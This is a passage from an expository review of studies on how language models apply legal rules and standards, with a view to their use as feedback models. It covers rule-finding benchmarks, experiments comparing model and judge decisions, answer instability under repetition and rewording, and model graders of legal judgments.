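Simpson and colleagues conclude that companies change their models without announcing it. The evidence is much stronger for Claude Opus than for Sonnet or GPT-5.4. Sonnet solved two fewer scenarios than before and GPT-5.4 solved two it had failed before, which could easily be random variation between runs. That is a poor explanation for Opus, which had failed the same seven scenarios on ten attempts each and then solved nearly all of them a month later.

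A fault in the testing software is harder to rule out, because the researchers have found such faults before. They once reported that GPT-5.3 solved 27 percent of 11 insurance scenarios, but the software had cut some answers short, and the corrected figure was 64 percent. They also withdrew a finding that GPT-5.4 solved only 7 of the 11 when set to reason briefly. In a new run it solved all 11, and they couldn't find any script that reproduced the old figure. An unannounced change to Claude Opus 4.6 most likely explains its improvement, but outsiders can't confirm this.

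Even an update that improves a model can cause trouble for a developer that uses another company's model to produce training labels. If the model applies an exception one way in March and another way in April, the preference model's training data will contain contradictory labels for the same kind of case. A developer can avoid this by running its own fixed copy of a model. Otherwise, it can regularly rerun a fixed set of test cases, as Simpson and colleagues did, but this detects only changes that affect those cases.

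By April the strongest models were getting nearly all of the test right. The researchers wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios, and four configurations of three models got between 18 and 20 of them right. Three of the four failed the same scenario, and only GPT-5.4 set to reason briefly got it right. At its default setting, GPT-5.4 didn't reason before answering and got that scenario wrong.

The rule engine scored 100 percent on every test, but this is little evidence of its quality, because Simpson and colleagues defined a correct answer as one that agrees with the formulas the engine runs. Comparing the engine with language models is more informative when somebody else has written the questions and answers.

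### Finding five rules among 200

The spacecraft statute fits on a page, and all of it is relevant. A company's policy for its AI system can be much longer, and only a few clauses are relevant to any one response. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 200 rules, five of which mattered in each scenario.

A language model extracted 11,145 simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to articles, contracts and book summaries, and 200 remained after filtering. Another model then made each rule more complicated in five rounds, for instance by adding a condition or turning a term into its opposite. In the last round it could add an exception, a conflicting rule that takes priority, or an obligation that nothing may override. For example, a rule requiring consent to transfer a contract gained an exception for transfers to an affiliated company. The average rule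 grew from 18 words to 71, so a set of 200 is roughly 14,000 words long.

To build each of the 96 scenarios, the researchers sampled five rules and had a model plan how the conclusion from one would feed into the next. The model then wrote a story passage for each step and merged the passages into a single account that never quotes the rules. The accounts average about 750 words, and human reviewers checked the results. Each tested model read the account, a question and all 200 rules, and had to answer the question and cite the rules it used.

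Yu and colleagues scored each model on the share of the five relevant rules it cited, the share of the rules it cited that it applied correctly, and the quality of its whole answer out of 100. The table shows average scores across all 96 scenarios for five of the 11 models.

| Model | Relevant rules cited (%) | Cited rules applied correctly (%) | Answer quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61 | 72 | 50 |
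| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 72 | 49 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66 | 56 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 66 | 30 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 59 | 45 | 25 |

Kimi found as many of the relevant rules as Claude did, but its answers were much worse because it misapplied more of them. Across all 11 models, the share of relevant rules both cited and applied correctly ranged from about 35 percent for rules with exceptions to 43 percent for rules with conflicts, or about two of five rules in a typical answer. Claude Opus 4.6 cited and correctly applied about half.

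The researchers describe three kinds of failure in detail. The first is a missed rule. In one scenario, a model correctly applied several smaller rules to a company's plan but never cited the rule under which those findings created a duty to pay specific sums, so it described the payments as pending when they were already due.

In the second, a model reversed an exception. The rule was that unpaid fees earn interest unless the parties have a written agreement to hold off. The parties had only an email promising to send a draft later, so the fees earned interest. The model correctly noticed that no written agreement existed, but concluded that the fees earned no interest. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake when it stated the diversity rule backwards in the $34,000 claim.

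The third is a lost dependency. One rule established that a corrected disclosure stopped a notification procedure. Two later rules depended on that result, but the model treated the first question as settled and analysed the other two as if the correction had never happened, though each step looked reasonable on its own.

Of the 1,056 answers, 72 percent missed at least one relevant rule, 55 percent misapplied at least one rule they cited, and 87 percent failed to connect the steps properly.

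Answers that cited all five rules did not reach sound conclusions more often. The final conclusion was faulty in 66 percent of them, compared with 64 percent of answers overall. This may be partly because some models cited many rules, which made it easier to include the right five without understanding them. The answers that cited all five also misapplied at least one cited rule more often than average, in 66 percent of cases.

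Yu and colleagues also gave three models only the five relevant rules. MiniMax cited 85 percent of them, and its answer quality rose from 25 to 40 out of 100. Searching through 200 rules therefore lowered MiniMax's score, but most of its lost marks had other causes. Average answer quality across the models was 68 when the longest chain of dependent conclusions had two steps, 40 when it had three, and 31 when it had four. However, chain length explained only a modest part of the differences between scenarios.

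These low scores warrant caution for several reasons. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, which probably lowered the results. One language model wrote the scenarios and reference answers, and another graded the responses. The grading model's rankings correlated with those of human graders at 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 between two humans. The rubric gave 18 of its 100 points for following the planned chain of reasoning, so an answer that reached the right conclusion through different reasoning could lose points.

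The rules are also odder than most real ones, because a model had complicated each of them five times. Yu and colleagues tested only language models, so it's unclear how well a careful human reader would do. The scores are better evidence of which steps are hardest for models than of how often a model would misread an ordinary company policy.

### Comparing a new case with a decided one

American courts generally follow precedent when the facts are similar, so a lawyer facing an unfavourable precedent looks for a factual difference important enough to justify another outcome. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2026), Zhang, Gray and colleagues divided this skill into three tasks, using artificial pairs of trade secret cases.

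In one of their illustrations, a company sues a former employee for taking its trade secrets. The employee knew the information was confidential, but the company had no security measures and had signed an agreement waiving confidentiality. In the precedent, another company with no security measures lost.

The first task is to list the differences that weaken the precedent. The employee's knowledge is one, because it helps the company and was missing from the precedent, which the other company lost. The waiver is also a difference, but it doesn't count, because it puts the company in an even weaker position than the one that lost.

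In the second task, the model decides whether a lawyer could emphasise a given difference and whether the other side could play it down. Knowledge of confidentiality bears on the broader question of whether the employee had notice that the information was secret. Nothing in the precedent showed that the employee there had notice, so the company's lawyer can emphasise the difference. Neither case has another fact that served the same purpose, so the other side can't play it down, which makes the difference *significant*. In the third task, the model has to find all the significant differences on its own.

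The actual test cases had four facts each. The models also received a diagram linking each fact to broader concerns by strong or weak connections. A fact favoring the other side can block a weak connection. A program computed the right answers. In the first and third tasks, an answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right. Zhang and colleagues gave each model 253 questions per task. The figures are percentages.

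| Model | List the differences | Analyse one difference | Find all significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.1 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 100 | 78.7 | 34.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 77.1 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 64.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 100 | 30.0 | 0 |

These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The fall between the second and third tasks is still surprising, because the third only combines the first two. Suppose a case pair has four differences, as one example in the paper does. If GPT-5 judged each correctly 92 percent of the time, independently, it would get the whole list right in

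$$0.92^4 \approx 0.72$$

or 72 percent of cases. It managed 23 percent. Small errors adding up can't explain a gap that large. The researchers generated different scenarios for each task, so the third set may simply have been harder, or the model may keep track of one difference well but lose its place when it has to follow several through the diagram. The paper also defines playing down a difference in two slightly different ways, so some answers marked wrong may have followed the other definition.

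Zhang and colleagues show one such error by GPT-OSS-120B. The model correctly listed four differences but then labeled one of them significant because it missed a fact in the precedent that served the same purpose. That fact was connected to the same issue by a different path through the diagram.

The paper's title refers to its finding that models produced more reasoning text when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers, although the researchers call the pattern consistent. Hard questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the pattern doesn't show that reasoning longer causes errors. The two versions of Qwen3 are better evidence because only one reasons before answering, and that version was far more accurate on both harder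 tasks.

A feedback model has to make a similar comparison when its prompt contains example decisions, as the 2022 prompts of Bai and colleagues did. It must decide whether a new pair of responses differs from the example in a way that matters. If the example favoured the shorter of two refund answers, but the shorter answer in the new pair leaves out the 15 percent deduction, the model should decide differently.

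### Splitting a rule into elements

Models do better on single steps than on whole chains, so several researchers have tried asking for the steps separately. A model decides whether the facts meet each of a rule's conditions, which lawyers call *elements*, and a program combines the answers.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, used LegalBench's hearsay task to test a method that combines a language model with a solver. A person first writes the rule as a formula, with separate elements for whether there is a statement, where someone made it and why a party is offering it. The model identifies the disputed issue, the statement and the claim it conveys, then decides which elements the facts meet. A solver then applies the formula. In one question, a party wants to prove that Martin punched James by showing that Martin smiled and nodded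 when an officer asked whether he had done it. The disputed issue is whether Martin punched James, the statement is the nod, and the claim it conveys is that he did.

The prompt includes opposites, such as "in court" and "out of court", so that a model that tends to say yes to every element has to choose between them.

OpenAI's o1 reached an F1 score of 0.929 with this method, compared with 0.714 when it answered directly after seeing a few examples. A high F1 score means that a model finds most of the real hearsay and rarely labels other evidence as hearsay. The smaller o3-mini rose from 0.74 to 0.867. Elsewhere the paper reports a gain of 12 to 14 points, which fits o3-mini but not o1. The test had only 95 questions, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

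Simpson and colleagues ran a larger comparison on nine LegalBench tasks with 949 questions. This is a fairer test of their engine than the spacecraft statute, because other people wrote the questions and answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each question and filled in the facts, and the engine applied the rule. Together they answered 94.8 percent correctly. Without the engine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 91.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 got 92.6 percent.

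The advantage was largest on tasks that combine several elements:

| Task | Questions | Sonnet 4.6 with engine (%) | Sonnet 4.6 alone (%) | Opus 4.7 alone (%) | GPT-5.4 alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 47 | 95.7 | 74.5 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Personal jurisdiction (a court's power over an out-of-state defendant) | 25 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| "J.Crew blocker" (a type of loan clause) | 27 | 100 | 59.3 | 96.3 | 92.6 |

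The researchers picked these three tasks because they suited the engine, and saw all the test questions while writing the hints that accompany the rules. To check for bias, they drew six more tasks at random and kept half of each task's questions aside until the hints were final. On these, the engine's advantage over the two Claude models was small and could have been due to chance. Most of the random tasks ask whether a single clause or post belongs to a category, so the engine has little to combine.

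LegalBench's standard worked examples are another cause of the engine's large lead over GPT-5.4 on the random tasks. With these examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered yes to 304 of 308 questions on one contract task. Without them, its accuracy on the held-back half of that task rose from 53.9 to 92.9 percent. The engine's lead on that half was 43 points with the standard prompt, but less than 5 points once the examples were removed.

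The gains also shrink as models improve. On the full set of 94 hearsay questions, adding the engine raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 76.6 to 90.4 percent, but it raised the stronger Opus 4.7's only from 83.0 to 86.2 percent. Opus did worse with the engine than Sonnet, which suggests filling in the facts was now the main source of error.

Wang and colleagues' solver made most models less accurate than a plain prompt, but their models had to write new formulas for every contract passage. In the hearsay tests, the rule was already a formula, so the model only had to supply the facts. The method seems to work best when the same rule applies to many cases and somebody can check the formula once.

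Sadowski and Chudziak rely on an expert to define the terms, the elements and the formula, and warn that adding more elements can overload a model. Simpson and colleagues have a language model write the formulas and check them against test cases. They concede that if a formula misstates the law, the engine will apply the mistake every time. They put the cost of running the engine at close to zero, but this assumes that the facts arrive as a filled-in form. When the facts come as text, a language model still has to read each case.

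A developer could split "do not give misleading advice" in the same way. The feedback model would answer whether the response leaves out a condition that applies to this customer, whether she would expect a different result because of the omission, and whether the difference would matter to her. A program can combine the three answers without error, and the separate answers would show which element the model got wrong. But the second and third questions are still standards, so the model would have to use judgment to answer them.

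## Experiments that change the facts or the wording of a case

There is often no answer key for how a legal standard applies, so researchers can't always mark a model's judgment as right or wrong. They can still change one detail of a case, keep everything else the same, and see whether the outcome changes. It should change if the new detail matters legally, such as a precedent pointing the other way, but not if the defendant is more likeable or the question is phrased differently.

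People don't reliably pass this kind of test either. The order in which evidence arrives shouldn't affect a criminal case, but it can influence even professional judges, according to Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*.

### Varying two things at once

Researchers often vary a relevant detail and an irrelevant one in the same experiment. In this invented example, 400 people each read one of four versions of an appeal against a conviction, with 100 per version. The table shows the percentage who uphold the conviction.

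| | Precedent supports the conviction | Precedent opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsympathetic defendant | 90 | 30 |
| Sympathetic defendant | 80 | 20 |

The effect of each detail is the difference between two averages:

$$\text{precedent: } \frac{90 + 80}{2} - \frac{30 + 20}{2} = 60 \qquad \text{sympathy: } \frac{90 + 30}{2} - \frac{80 + 20}{2} = 10$$

These readers mostly follow precedent, but sympathy slightly affects their decisions. A *formalist* decides cases only by the legal rules. A *realist* account of judging holds that considerations such as fairness and sympathy also shape decisions.

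Each person reads only one version, because anyone who saw two would notice what had changed. A model doesn't remember earlier runs, so researchers can test it on all four versions as many times as they like.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal, with small changes to the materials. The briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue. The researchers varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

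The professors were wrong. The weak precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, and the defendant's characteristics had a large effect, according to a summary that Bownds (2017) quotes in *Decision-making*.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave nearly the same task to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 of the federal judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, the reverse of the judges' pattern. Law students in an earlier version of the experiment had also followed precedent and ignored sympathy.

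Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in other prompts told it to take sympathy into account. They report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

That post, which Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, attributes the tendency to the model's architecture. The experiment can't show this, because failed prompts on a single model are equally compatible with a habit that GPT-4o picked up in training and that different training might remove. Posner later gave an explanation based on training. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said in an April 2026 lecture that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions,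 which give formal reasons and leave out whatever else influenced the judges.

With only 31 judges, each comparison is between groups of about 15 and 16. The margin of error on a difference between groups that small is roughly 35 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent on the judges. The precedent was also deliberately weak. Posner and Saran write that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did, but a lawyer could reasonably think that a weak precedent deserves little weight, in which case GPT-4o may have given it too much.

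### A car accident under a rule or a standard

A second pair of experiments bears more directly on the difference between rules and standards. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The accident happened in Kansas and both sides lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. Each judge had to decide which state's law applied.

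The answer depended on which state the court was in. Wyoming courts follow an old rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If the accident happened in Kansas, a Wyoming court would apply Kansas law. A South Dakota court would weigh several connections, including both sides' shared home in Nebraska, and would probably apply Nebraska law. The researchers also varied which side was more sympathetic, which gave eight versions of the case.

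Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. They found no sympathy effect.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this problem to GPT-5, which reached the legally expected result in every version, under both the rule and the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did the same. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they made errors even under the rule.

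Posner and Saran are cautious about the word "error", which they define, following the original experiment, as a departure from the law. A standard gives judges discretion, so a judge who departs from its most obvious reading may be using that discretion properly. The comparison is therefore fairest under the Wyoming rule, where the place of the accident settles the question. Under the South Dakota standard, a perfect score means only that GPT-5 always chose the result that a straightforward reading suggests.

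The task also favours the models in other ways. Choosing between two states' laws is technical work that federal judges can hand to their law clerks, but the 61 judges had to do it alone in under an hour. The original experiment had been public for several years before GPT-5 came out, so GPT-5 may have seen the problem in training. A model that always gets one contrived problem right could still do much worse when state and federal law conflict or the governing precedent is unclear.

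### Strictness or missing discretion

One way to read these results is that the models did what a court is supposed to do. The sympathetic details were designed to be legally irrelevant, so a defendant whose appeal fails because he seems unpleasant has a legitimate complaint. GPT-4o would not have rejected his appeal for that reason.

Posner and Saran lean towards the second reading, in which the judges' apparent weakness is a strength. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their argument that human judges can depart from rules that "would produce bad outcomes from a moral, social, or policy standpoint". They treat the similarity between GPT-4o's decisions and the students' as a clue that it judged less well. They reason that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. Posner made the same point in a lecture by asking the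 audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

This argument assumes that experienced judges differ from students in ways that make them better judges. But experience could also make judges careless about precedent or more confident in their first impressions. Neither experiment measured whether the judges' departures from the law produced better outcomes, so the results don't show whether those departures reflect wisdom or bias.

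The car accident case makes the discretion reading harder to defend. If judges depart from the law to do justice in the individual case, we would expect them to favour the more sympathetic side, and they didn't. *Law matters less than we thought*, a summary for lawyers by Spamann and Klerman (2023), adds that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to apply the old place-of-accident rule instead. That looks more like habit or misunderstanding than discretion. But the judges did lean towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard, and Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft reports that many chose full compensation even where the law seemed to cap the damages, perhaps because they thought the cap unfair.

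Even when sympathy plays no part, applying a legal term can require a choice of values. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, use the classic example of a park sign that bans vehicles. A dictionary may define a vehicle as a means of carrying or transporting something, which covers a baby stroller, but few people would want the sign to keep strollers out. To exempt strollers, a reader has to consider what harm the rule is meant to prevent. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes the related objection that asking a model for a term's ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer.

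When the law leaves a choice open, models can be very consistent and still disagree. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (2026) describes a test in which five models advised someone who had made a promise and then received a more profitable offer. The person could break the contract and fully compensate the other side. On the same facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent of the time. Either model would look like a consistent formalist if tested alone, but the law can't explain their consistency if they consistently give opposite advice. A developer who chose one of them as a feedback model would also be choosing its view of promises.

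Strictness helps a feedback model when its written principle is a rule. It is less clearly useful for a principle like "do not give misleading advice", because a strict model might approve the laptop answer that leaves out the deduction. Someone writing a principle may also want the model to consider something that law treats as irrelevant, such as a customer's distress. GPT-4o's resistance to prompting in the war crimes experiment suggests that telling the model to do so may not be enough.

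### The same question twenty times

Models look dependable in the two formalism experiments, but other research from 2025 found that they can reach opposite outcomes when nothing about the case changes.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) ask whether language models decide hard cases partly by chance. They open with a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court permanently removed from the bench after he decided a child custody case by tossing a coin.

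They took 500 federal appeals in which one of the three judges thought the other side should have won. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into five paragraphs, three on the facts and one for each side's strongest arguments. It also changed the names, because models had probably read the original opinions in training. The summaries averaged 665 words, much longer than LegalBench's fact patterns. The researchers then asked three models each question 20 times, in the same words and with the randomness setting at zero.

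They called a model *unstable* on a question if its 20 answers weren't unanimous:

| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 | 50.4 |

The reasoning model o1 was unstable on 14 of 50 questions (28 percent), though its randomness setting was fixed at a higher level. All four models are now old, and later models may be more stable.

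The definition of instability is strict. If a model favours the same side with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that 20 runs include at least one disagreement is

$$1 - p^{20} - (1-p)^{20}$$

A model that picks the same side 95 percent of the time will therefore look unstable over 20 runs on 64 percent of questions, and one that does so 99 percent of the time will look unstable on 18 percent. On many of the questions where GPT-4o and Gemini were unstable, only one or two answers out of 20 differed from the rest. The percentages show how often an answer can change, and a second run would differ from the first considerably less often.

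A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite results on the same question, and found no unsound legal analysis. The answers differed only in how the model weighed the arguments. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than "necessary to serve the state interest", which is a standard. A model found the standard met when it upheld the restriction and not met when it struck the restriction down. Grading the explanations, as the German and Chinese studies did, would not have exposed this inconsistency.

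Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also compared the models' answers with the courts' decisions. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9 percent of the time, Claude 52.9 percent and Gemini 46.4 percent. The paper describes GPT-4o and Claude as significantly better than chance and Gemini as worse, with a margin of error of about 1 point. But this margin is calculated as if all 10,000 answers per model were independent, when they are 20 repetitions of 500 questions. Treating each question as one observation gives a margin of around 4 points, and none of the three scores is then clearly different from chance.

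That isn't necessarily a failure, since the judges themselves disagreed. The models agreed with each other far more often, 70 to 79 percent of the time. Similar training may explain this, or the summaries may have favored one side on some questions.

### Nine ways to ask about one policy

Repeating a question shows only the random part of the problem. Rewording it can also reveal systematic errors that depend on how someone asks.

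In a 2024 insurance dispute, US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", because the case depended on whether the word covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He argued that models might help with such questions because they learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 138 invented insurance claims, each of which about 30 ordinary English speakers had judged in an earlier study.

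The researchers asked about every claim in nine ways. They asked whether John was covered, offering the answers as "yes or no" and as "no or yes". They also asked whether he was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed that he was covered, and whether it agreed or disagreed that he was not. In the last two versions, the model had to choose between lettered options, in either order. Someone who understands the claim should reach the same decision about John all nine times, although a tired person might misread the double negatives.

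They ran these questions on 15 models and took the more probable of "yes" and "no" as the answer. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim, only 9 produced the same decision under all nine wordings. The table shows how many of the nine wordings led to the same decision for the two largest instruction-tuned models.

| Wordings that gave the majority decision | GPT-4: number of claims | Llama 3.3 70B: number of claims |
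|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 of 9 | 63 | 2 |
| 7 of 9 | 57 | 78 |
| 6 of 9 | 9 | 33 |
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 25 |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than the headline figure suggests. About 18 percent of its answers differed from its majority answer on the same claim, and on almost half of the claims at most one wording produced a different answer. Across the 15 models, most of the inconsistency came from questions that asked a model to disagree, or to agree with a negative statement. But even without the four wordings that caused the most inconsistency, answers to the other five were unanimous on only 33 percent of claims.

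Much of this has little to do with insurance. Suppose a model tends to say "yes" whatever the question. It will say yes when asked whether John is covered, and yes again when asked whether he is not covered. These answers contradict each other without any change in how the model interprets landscaping, if it interprets it at all. Three of the 15 models gave the same answer to all 138 claims in the plain yes-or-no version. A developer can similarly check a feedback model for a bias towards the letter (A) by swapping the two responses and asking again.

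The models also matched ordinary readers only moderately well. GPT-4 with the plain yes-or-no question did best. After the researchers chose the best cutoff for turning its probabilities into decisions, it predicted the human majority on 83 percent of claims, while always answering "covered" would have been right on 61 percent. In one claim it missed, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through her floor, but her policy covered a sudden flow of *water* from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 percent of people did.

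These results are weaker evidence about current models. Apart from GPT-4, Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little or no training beyond the basic stages, because they were testing Newsom's argument about the sheer amount of training data. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. A 2026 model that reasons before it answers would probably handle "do you disagree that John is not covered" much better, but it might not be steadier on the close claims.

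### How a model can be both steady and unsteady

Sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions in the war crimes appeal, but the model gave a different answer on 43 percent of the split appeals when nothing had changed. The kind of case probably explains much of the difference.

A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose each case gives the language model a *margin*, which measures how strongly the facts and the law favour one side. Rewording the question then adds or subtracts a small amount. With the same S-shaped curve that turns score gaps into probabilities for a preference model, the chance of deciding for that side is

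$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{margin} + \text{shift})}}$$

| | Clear case, margin 4 | Close case, margin 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, no shift | 98% | 57% |
| New wording, shift of −1 | 95% | 33% |

The same small push hardly matters in the clear case but reverses the usual outcome in the close one. The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the experiments. The car accident had a clear legal answer, at least under the rule, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose their appeals because judges had split on them.

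It also means that the sympathy results are weaker evidence than they appear. In this model, if a sympathetic defendant shifted GPT-5 by 1 in a case with a margin of 4, GPT-5 would still reach the expected result almost every time, so a perfect score does not rule out a small bias. GPT-4o's strong response to precedent suggests that its margins were also large in the war crimes appeal, so a modest sympathy effect could have gone unseen there too. Varying sympathy in the split appeals would test for this directly, because a small bias would change many outcomes there.

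Closeness explains only part of the instability, and which cases are close seems to vary by model. In the repetition study, all three models were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance, but most of the instability was specific to individual models.

The type of change probably matters as well. Court opinions often state that a judge must not decide out of sympathy, so a model has many examples from which to learn that sympathetic details are irrelevant. It has few examples showing that "do you disagree that John is not covered?" should lead to the same decision as "is John covered?".

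People also agree with each other less on some legal questions than on others, and models seem to find the same ones difficult. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared how people and models classified texts on 14 questions about legal philosophy. On the two questions where people agreed with each other least (about 51 and 53 percent of the time), the models' agreement with people was also among the lowest (48 and 54 percent). On the five where people agreed with each other most (76 to 81 percent), the models also agreed with people most. The study measured agreement rather than how steady a model's answers are, but it suggests that developers can partly predict where a model will be unreliable from where people disagree.

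A developer can handle random variation by asking a feedback model the same question 20 times and using the share of answers for each side as a soft label, so a 14 to 6 split becomes 0.70. Repetition doesn't correct a shift caused by the wording, because all 20 runs use the same wording. For that, the developer also has to vary the wording, including that of the written policy, and average over the versions. Cases that average near 0.50 still have no clear answer. For such cases in court, Posner said he would want a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

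## Models as graders of legal answers

The studies so far mostly asked a model to answer a legal question itself. A model that marks law exams does something closer to a feedback model's job, because it applies a marking scheme to somebody else's answer. But an exam grader usually also receives a reference answer, which a feedback model doesn't have, and it gives each exam answer a mark, while a feedback model usually compares two responses.

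Researchers check grader models by measuring how closely a grader agrees with other grader models, with human experts, or with its own earlier marks on the same script. Graders can agree perfectly, even on a measure such as kappa, and still all be wrong.

### Three judgments that the committee failed

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* tested three models on the 2025 exam that lawyers must pass to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small model trained mainly on Polish text. All three could search statutes, commentary and earlier rulings. On the 50 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 scored 74 percent and Bielik 70 percent. Claude had answered only 30 questions when time ran out, 20 of them correctly.

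Each model then wrote a judgment in a set case, and the exam committee marked it out of 100. The team gave GPT-4o the same judgments to mark, along with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. Each cell shows the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
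| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Ruling and its logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

Candidates need 50 points and no fundamental errors, so all three models failed. By the grader model's marks, all three would have passed easily.

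The committee gave no marks for legal provisions because the models cited articles that don't exist, misapplied real ones, or repeated those in the exam question without analysing them. It found Claude's ruling largely correct but its reasoning contradictory. The grader model still gave Claude 28 of 30 for its use of the law, even though Claude had misapplied it.

Bielik's judgment shows that the grader could find a mistake and still misjudge its importance. The case concerned an incomplete document in a company's bid. Under Article 107(2) of the procurement law, the purchaser should have asked the company to complete it. Bielik applied Article 107(3) instead, and the committee concluded that Bielik had misidentified the central legal issue. The grader model called the use of the wrong paragraph a "minor discrepancy" and deducted 2 points. It also deducted 2 points from each of the other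 two judgments, with one mild criticism of each.

The committee knew that models had written the judgments, because secrecy rules prevented the team from hiding it. Knowing this may have made the committee grade more harshly, but it probably can't fully explain a gap of 28 points on legal provisions, since some of the cited articles don't exist. The study covers only three judgments in one case, however, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

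The paper also reports that factual correctness averaged 72 percent across the models while legal reasoning stayed below 40 percent, but it doesn't explain how the team calculated either figure. The committee's marks support the figure for legal reasoning, since no model earned more than a third of the 90 points for substance, but not the one for factual correctness, since the models earned only 4 to 8 of the 30 points for analysing the facts. The 72 percent may come from the multiple-choice test, where the scores were similar.

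A feedback model that is equally lenient to every response can still rank two responses correctly. The Polish grader agreed with the committee that Bielik's judgment was the worst, but disagreed by ranking Claude's above GPT-4.1's. It also scored GPT-4.1's judgment only 3 points above Bielik's, while the committee scored it 29 points above. A preference model trained on such marks would learn that GPT-4.1's and Bielik's judgments were almost equally good.

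### Style and length

The Polish team concludes that the grader overvalued a conventional style and long answers, but the grader's marks don't show this directly. For language, it marked GPT-4.1 and Claude only 1 point higher than the committee did. Of the 51 points by which it overmarked GPT-4.1, 50 were for legal provisions and analysis of the facts. If polished writing helped, it must have done so by making the legal analysis look better than it was. The committee members admitted that GPT-4.1's judgment had at first looked legitimate to them too.

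The evidence on length is even weaker. Claude wrote the longest judgment, at more than 3,500 words, and got the highest mark. But Bielik's judgment, which the committee found too brief to understand, scored only 5 points lower, and the grader criticised it for being verbose. A direct test would be to give the grader short and long versions of the same judgment.

Other research makes such a bias plausible. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, cites evidence that grader models favour long answers. Human examiners also give higher marks to answers that are longer, use more legal jargon or are even just more legibly handwritten, and they mark closer to another examiner's mark when they know it. Training a feedback model to imitate human markers could therefore teach it the same preferences.

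### Finding an error and correcting it

Although the Polish grader was lenient, a larger study of Chinese criminal judgments suggests that models can usually find legal errors in other people's work, at least when the error is one of a few known types. For *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) annotated 8,700 judgments and planted errors in some of them. Some of the altered judgments convicted the defendant of the wrong offence or left out an offence. Others imposed a prison term or fine outside the legal limits, or ignored facts that should have affected the sentence.

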